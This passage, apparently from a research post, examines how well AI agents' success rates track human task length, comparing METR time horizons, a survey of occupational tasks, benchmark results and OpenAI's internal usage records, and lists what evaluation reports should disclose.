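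In the study, the first message in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for something that would take a person over an hour. Codex users seem to hand over the largest piece first and refine it afterwards. If people do the same on Claude.ai, their corrections and refinements probably explain more of the flat curve there than carefully splitting up tasks does.

### Answers judged by experienced workers

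Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, chose the tasks themselves, so the results don't depend on which tasks users choose. They kept the O\*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. From these they built 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, each with all the necessary information in the prompt. For each example, five of 41 language models each gave one answer, with no human help.

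People with experience of the relevant work gave more than 60,000 ratings. They first judged whether an example was realistic, and Mertens and colleagues dropped the unrealistic ones. They also reported how long the task would take a person, then rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% a 9.

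Success fell only slightly with length. Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

log-odds of a score of at least 7 = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time)

where the time appears to be in minutes, since no other unit gives an average near 60%. A task ten times as long has log-odds 0.27 lower, which near the average means a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower. The table compares this curve with one that has the same success rate at one hour but METR's typical slope for a single agent, a fall of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling.

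| Human time | Curve of Mertens and colleagues | Same success at one hour, METR's typical slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 22% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 7% |

A time horizon would be a poor summary of the flatter curve. The models fail nearly a third of ten-minute tasks, but their 50% time horizon of about 100 hours would make them sound very capable. A time horizon would also exaggerate small improvements. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. On such a flat curve, that gain is equivalent to a roughly fortyfold increase in task length at a fixed success rate. Mertens and colleagues calculate that this task length doubles every 2.7 months, but for this reason they prefer to report the change in success rates.

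They considered several explanations for the difference from METR. When they fitted the data of Kwa and colleagues, they got a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in length, four times as steep as their own. Removing the shortest tasks changed it only to −0.99. The real gap may be wider, because the −1.08 seems to come from pooling weak and strong models, which flattens the curve. METR's typical slope for a single agent is equivalent to about −2. In the survey, by contrast, most individual models' curves were no steeper than the pooled one.

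Errors in the reported times would also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from −1.08, and they consider an error that large implausible. METR's experience supports them. If 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four, the typical error is only about a factor of two.

The results by occupation don't fit the idea that task length matters in software but not elsewhere. The table shows six of the 22 occupational groups. The groups include only tasks with a substantial written part, so the construction tasks, for example, don't involve laying bricks.

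| Kind of work | Average human time | Success | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 hours | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 hours | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 63.9% | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 hours | 64.9% | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Construction and extraction | 12.1 hours | 68.4% | −0.04 (not significant) |
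| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% | +0.07 (not significant) |

The slope for computer and mathematical work is almost the same as the overall one, so the format of the tasks is a more likely explanation than the subject. METR's agents work through a long task in many steps, and an early mistake can ruin the result. In the survey, a model wrote one answer of no more than 700 words and had no files to open or programs to run. The average computer and mathematical task would take a person 20 hours, but much of that time probably goes to finding information, testing and rework, which the survey left out. The model may therefore have had about as much to do for a 20-hour task as for a one-hour task. Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit could also have hurt answers to long tasks, which would have made the curve steeper. Most answers were well under the limit, so this effect was probably small.

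Screening may also have flattened the curve. The survey excluded long tasks that GPT-4 classified as unsuitable for a language model, just as users might not bring such tasks to Claude.

### Benchmarks on which length hardly matters

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, includes a rule for when a time horizon is meaningful. METR collected published results on nine benchmarks and fitted its logistic curve wherever it had scores for individual tasks or for groups of tasks that differed in difficulty. If more than half of the models on a benchmark had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of human time, METR left the benchmark out of its main analysis. At that slope, the odds of failure rise by 28% with each doubling. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 44% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 1/47 of its 50% horizon.

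Mertens and colleagues found an overall slope of about 0.08 per doubling of task length, a third of this minimum. The slope is below the minimum in all 22 of their occupational groups, even allowing for sampling error.

METR could apply the rule only where it had detailed results. For benchmarks with a single overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average in its own software tests. Horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and programming tasks, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or web pages. For OSWorld, the only image-based benchmark, METR assumed that task length matters as much as it does in software. The models were clearly worse at this work in 2025, but the "100 times shorter" figure depends heavily on that assumption.

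Video length did not reliably predict how well models answered questions about videos. On the Video-MME benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend, METR estimated that the model would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. On LongVideoBench, models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

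Because long videos might simply contain more irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much footage each question requires. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR's explanation is that the questions stay about the same length, so a longer video doesn't add many steps to the work.

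This result is evidence against video length as a predictor of success, but video length isn't the same as human time. Someone who can skip through an hour-long video may find the answer in two minutes. Human time might have predicted success better, but METR found no timed human attempts to test this. The price of a freelance software job is a similarly indirect measure of human time, and it doesn't predict success either.

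Human time can also become a worse predictor of success as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its remaining failures may have more to do with faulty questions or gaps in its knowledge than with how long the questions take people. A steep drop in success as human time rises can also be misleading. METR suspects that the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, are harder in ways other than taking longer, so lengthening a task with more tedious work of the same kind might not produce the same drop.

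### When to sort tasks by human time

Reporting success by human task length is useful when longer tasks have more steps that depend on earlier ones, and when success falls clearly as tasks get longer. METR's software tasks meet both conditions over most of their range, but not between two and 30 minutes. Single written answers and questions about a video don't seem to meet the first condition.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking this for every set of tasks by plotting each task's human time against its difficulty for AI, estimated from the models' results. They consider the check especially important when evaluators add longer tasks or apply time horizons to new fields. A nearly flat line through the points is a warning against using a time horizon.

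Length can still matter when the line is flat, because the tasks may all be of similar length, the time estimates may be poor, or averaging over kinds of work may hide a slope within each one. If the line is still flat after an evaluator has dealt with these problems, overall success rates for each kind of work are more informative. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, construction tasks took slightly longer than legal tasks on average, but the models' success rate on them was almost 19 points higher. A chart sorted only by length would hide that difference. For conversations, it may be better to sort tasks by the number of user messages or corrections, which separates what Claude did alone from what it did with help.

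Human task time can be a useful weight even when it predicts success poorly. Anthropic weights Claude's success rate on each task by the share of the working day the task takes, to estimate how much of a job Claude could do successfully. Data entry workers score highly on this measure even though users brought Claude only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two, reading and entering data from documents, takes most of their time. If one of a worker's nine tasks fills six hours of an eight-hour day, and Claude succeeds at that task 90% of the time and never at the others, its average success rate across the nine tasks is 10%, but its success rate weighted by human time is about 68%.

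## Why tests and usage records give different answers

In November 2026, OpenAI and METR published results for agents working without human help, two days apart, and the results look very different. Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks. EconoTimes reported that in OpenAI's records for October, agents succeeded alone on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

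### A twelvefold gap

Comparing these results requires a rough time horizon for OpenAI's records. The geometric midpoints of the two buckets are 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the square roots of 2 × 4 and 4 × 8), which are one doubling apart. Success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so the log-odds fall by about 0.46 per doubling. They reach zero about 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, which puts the 50% point at

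2.8 ÷ 2^0.35 ≈ 2.2 hours

This is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

A straight line can always be drawn through two points, so the data can't show whether a straight line is wrong. The result is also sensitive to errors in the two rates. If the true rates were 50% and 31%, the same calculation would give 2.8 hours, and if they were 42% and 39%, it would give 28 minutes. Extending the line to 80% success gives about 16 minutes, which is in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly changes with the time it takes a human.

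Comparing success rates at the same task length is safer. The table is based on the assumptions that METR's best model has a horizon of 27 hours and that its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, which is METR's typical slope.

| Human time | METR's best model, estimated | OpenAI's researchers, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 88% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 79% | 35% |

The rates differ by more than 40 percentage points in both buckets, so the gap is large even if "twelvefold" is imprecise.

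Naam calculated larger gaps at 80% success, where METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The similar result for Google suggests that the gap isn't due only to OpenAI's classifier. However, Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on another index, and an error in that conversion would affect both ratios. Horizons at 80% also depend heavily on the choice of curve.

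Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The two-bucket calculation also shows slower growth, but the difference is smaller. It gives a horizon of about 51 minutes for March and 2.2 hours for October, a doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's trend.

Some differences between the two methods widen the gap by raising METR's figure or lowering OpenAI's, while others narrow it.

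### Whose hours

METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to a project. OpenAI described its September labels only as the estimated time "a human" would take. If those estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a two-hour task in OpenAI's records contains more work than a two-hour task in METR's suite, and this difference widens the gap between the test results and the usage records.

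The difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could explain the whole gap between tests and usage records. When METR compared outside contractors with maintainers on a few issues from its own code, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, 2.2 hours of a maintainer's work would take a contractor between 11 and 40 hours.

But the ratio is probably smaller for long tasks. Those issues took the maintainers 20 minutes or less, and the contractors needed 64 to 93 extra minutes on each. If the extra time is mostly spent learning the code and doesn't grow with the task, a newcomer would need about 3.7 hours for a 2.2-hour task. The gap would then shrink from a factor of 12 to about seven. OpenAI's internal systems may take much longer to learn than METR's repository, so the true effect could be larger.

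OpenAI could measure the difference by applying its estimation method to METR's public tasks, many of which have measured human times. Until someone does this, nobody can convert OpenAI's hours into METR's.

Errors in METR's labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In March, METR couldn't rule out a correction that would cut its horizons by as much as 60%. If that cut applied to the new suite, it would reduce 27 hours to about 11, which is still five times OpenAI's figure. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts lengthens horizons, so leaving them out narrows the gap.

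### Passing tests and passing review

An automatic test checks only what its author thought to check, so code can pass it and still be unacceptable to the people who would maintain it. METR (2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

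Because reviewers can disagree about good work, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR rescaled the models' merge rates relative to that 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. On this scale, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

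Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. In other cases the change broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests. METR got similar results when it used a more lenient standard and counted any change that a maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way to being ready.

METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The study also doesn't show whether the problem is getting better or worse. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was only weakly significant. It fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

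Larger changes may fare worse. The original human changes in METR's August 2025 study averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample, and none of the changes reviewed in the METR study was ready to merge. The researchers checked for five kinds of fault, including missing functionality, too few tests and poor documentation. But the reviewers weren't maintainers and the agent used a single model, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of size.

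Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains in its analysis of flaws in coding benchmarks that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. Such rejections would narrow the gap by lowering agents' test scores. They were rare in METR's sample. For 27 issues, maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid change for only one issue.

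If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, METR's estimated success rates of 88% and 79% would fall to 44% and 40%, close to OpenAI's 46% and 35%. There would be no 50% time horizon, because success would stay below 50% even on the shortest tasks. The match is probably a coincidence. The SWE-bench results come from older models and mostly from tasks of under an hour, and METR's time horizon tasks have their own scoring programs and checks for cheating.

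Differences in scoring also widen the gap, but only if OpenAI's standard for success is stricter than METR's. It may be stricter, because a researcher who receives working but messy code can ask the agent to tidy it, and the task then no longer counts as an unassisted success. If the researcher accepts the code because it runs, OpenAI's standard is about as loose as an automatic test. It could even be looser, which would narrow the gap, because a classifier can count a result as a success when it would have failed a test.

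A stricter standard can still greatly lower the success rates of current models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Vague requests and unfamiliar code

METR's instructions have to be complete enough for an agent to finish without asking questions. A researcher may type a single sentence and expect the agent to work out the rest. This difference widens the gap between tests and usage records, because an agent that misunderstands the request will need a correction.

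In *HiL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on database tasks fell by more than half when the model had to ask for missing details. But Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that were nearly impossible without those details, and nobody has measured how often requests at OpenAI are that incomplete.

Strong models also have trouble when the instructions are complete but complicated. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Researchers' requests probably leave such choices to the agent more often than METR's checkable tasks do.

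The way models are trained may add to this difference. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. METR's checkable tasks therefore resemble the work that models have been trained on most.

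Evidence about unfamiliar code is mixed. An agent at OpenAI has to work with internal systems that may be poorly documented, while a METR task comes with the necessary files. Yet OpenAI reported in September that its staff found agents particularly good at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems had seen attendance fall in 2026, and one had stopped holding them. Researchers may simply have preferred asking an agent to waiting for a colleague, but these reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents generally fail on unfamiliar systems.

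### Which tasks and which models

Differences between kinds of work are large enough to account for the gap. The odds of success estimated for METR's best model are seven to eight times those in OpenAI's records. At OpenAI, the odds of unassisted success were about 11 times as high for monitoring training runs as for writing serving code. The same agent could therefore have a much longer horizon on a test suite of tasks like monitoring than on one of tasks like writing serving code.

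Researchers' choice of tasks probably narrows the gap. They have little reason to delegate work they expect an agent to fail at. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens agents produced at OpenAI. If researchers had delegated a random sample of their work, the success rate would probably have been lower.

METR's figure is for the best of the public models it tested, and METR checks that each model has enough tokens to finish. OpenAI's is an average over whatever models and effort settings people used in October. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's possible reasons for the increase included shifts to more expensive models and changes in how the models behaved and in the software around them.

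Weaker models or lower settings would widen the gap, but older models are unlikely to explain much of it. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a twelvefold difference corresponds to about 13 months of progress, and OpenAI's researchers are very unlikely to rely mainly on models that old. They may also have had access to unreleased models better than any METR tested, which would narrow the gap.

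### Stepping in too early

Researchers at OpenAI may correct a mistake that the agent would have fixed alone, which lowers OpenAI's unassisted success rate. This can't happen in METR's tests, so it widens the gap.

This would explain the most if every agent that succeeded with help would also have succeeded without it. The true unassisted rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks in October would then equal the overall rate, which was 50% if 30% of successes involved help and 70% if half of them did. With the same slope as before, these rates imply horizons of 5.7 and about 20 hours, respectively.

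The real effect is probably much smaller. Most OpenAI researchers run several agents at once, so they can't correct every mistake as it happens. OpenAI also concluded in September that agents still needed "significant human steering" to succeed, especially on complex tasks. But that conclusion is based on the same kind of records. Only an experiment in which researchers sometimes don't step in could show how often agents would have recovered on their own.

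These explanations overlap, so multiplying their effects would count some of them twice. For example, a correction may be necessary because the request was vague, and the request may be vague because the researcher assumes knowledge of the code. Differences in time labels, kinds of work and the standard for success could each account for most of the gap, and the published figures can't show how much each contributes.

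### What a report should disclose

Readers can compare two success curves only if they know how each was made. The table lists what a report should disclose, with METR's time horizons and OpenAI's September report as examples.

| What to disclose | METR | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of human time | Timed attempts, or estimates where there are no usable times | Estimates, with no details of the method |
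| Who the human is | A skilled person new to the project | "A human" |
| Rule for success | A scoring program, with a pass mark for each task | An AI classifier's judgement, without published criteria |
| Rule for intervention | No human help | Not defined |
| Denominator | All runs, with less weight on tasks from large families | Tasks with a clear outcome, or only successful tasks for the share with help |
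| Counts per bucket | A plot of every task by length | Only a minimum of 50 sessions and 50 users per point |
| Exclusions | Failed human attempts, when setting human times | Uncertain outcomes |
| Task mix | A list of topics, with most tasks kept private | Tokens by phase of research, but not by time bucket |

Companies can provide much of this without revealing confidential work. For each time bucket, a usage report could give the number of tasks the agent completed alone, completed with help, failed, and left with an uncertain outcome. Readers could use those counts to calculate the overall and unassisted success rates, the share of successes that involved help, and the effect of leaving out uncertain cases. The same counts for each main kind of work would also show changes in the task mix.
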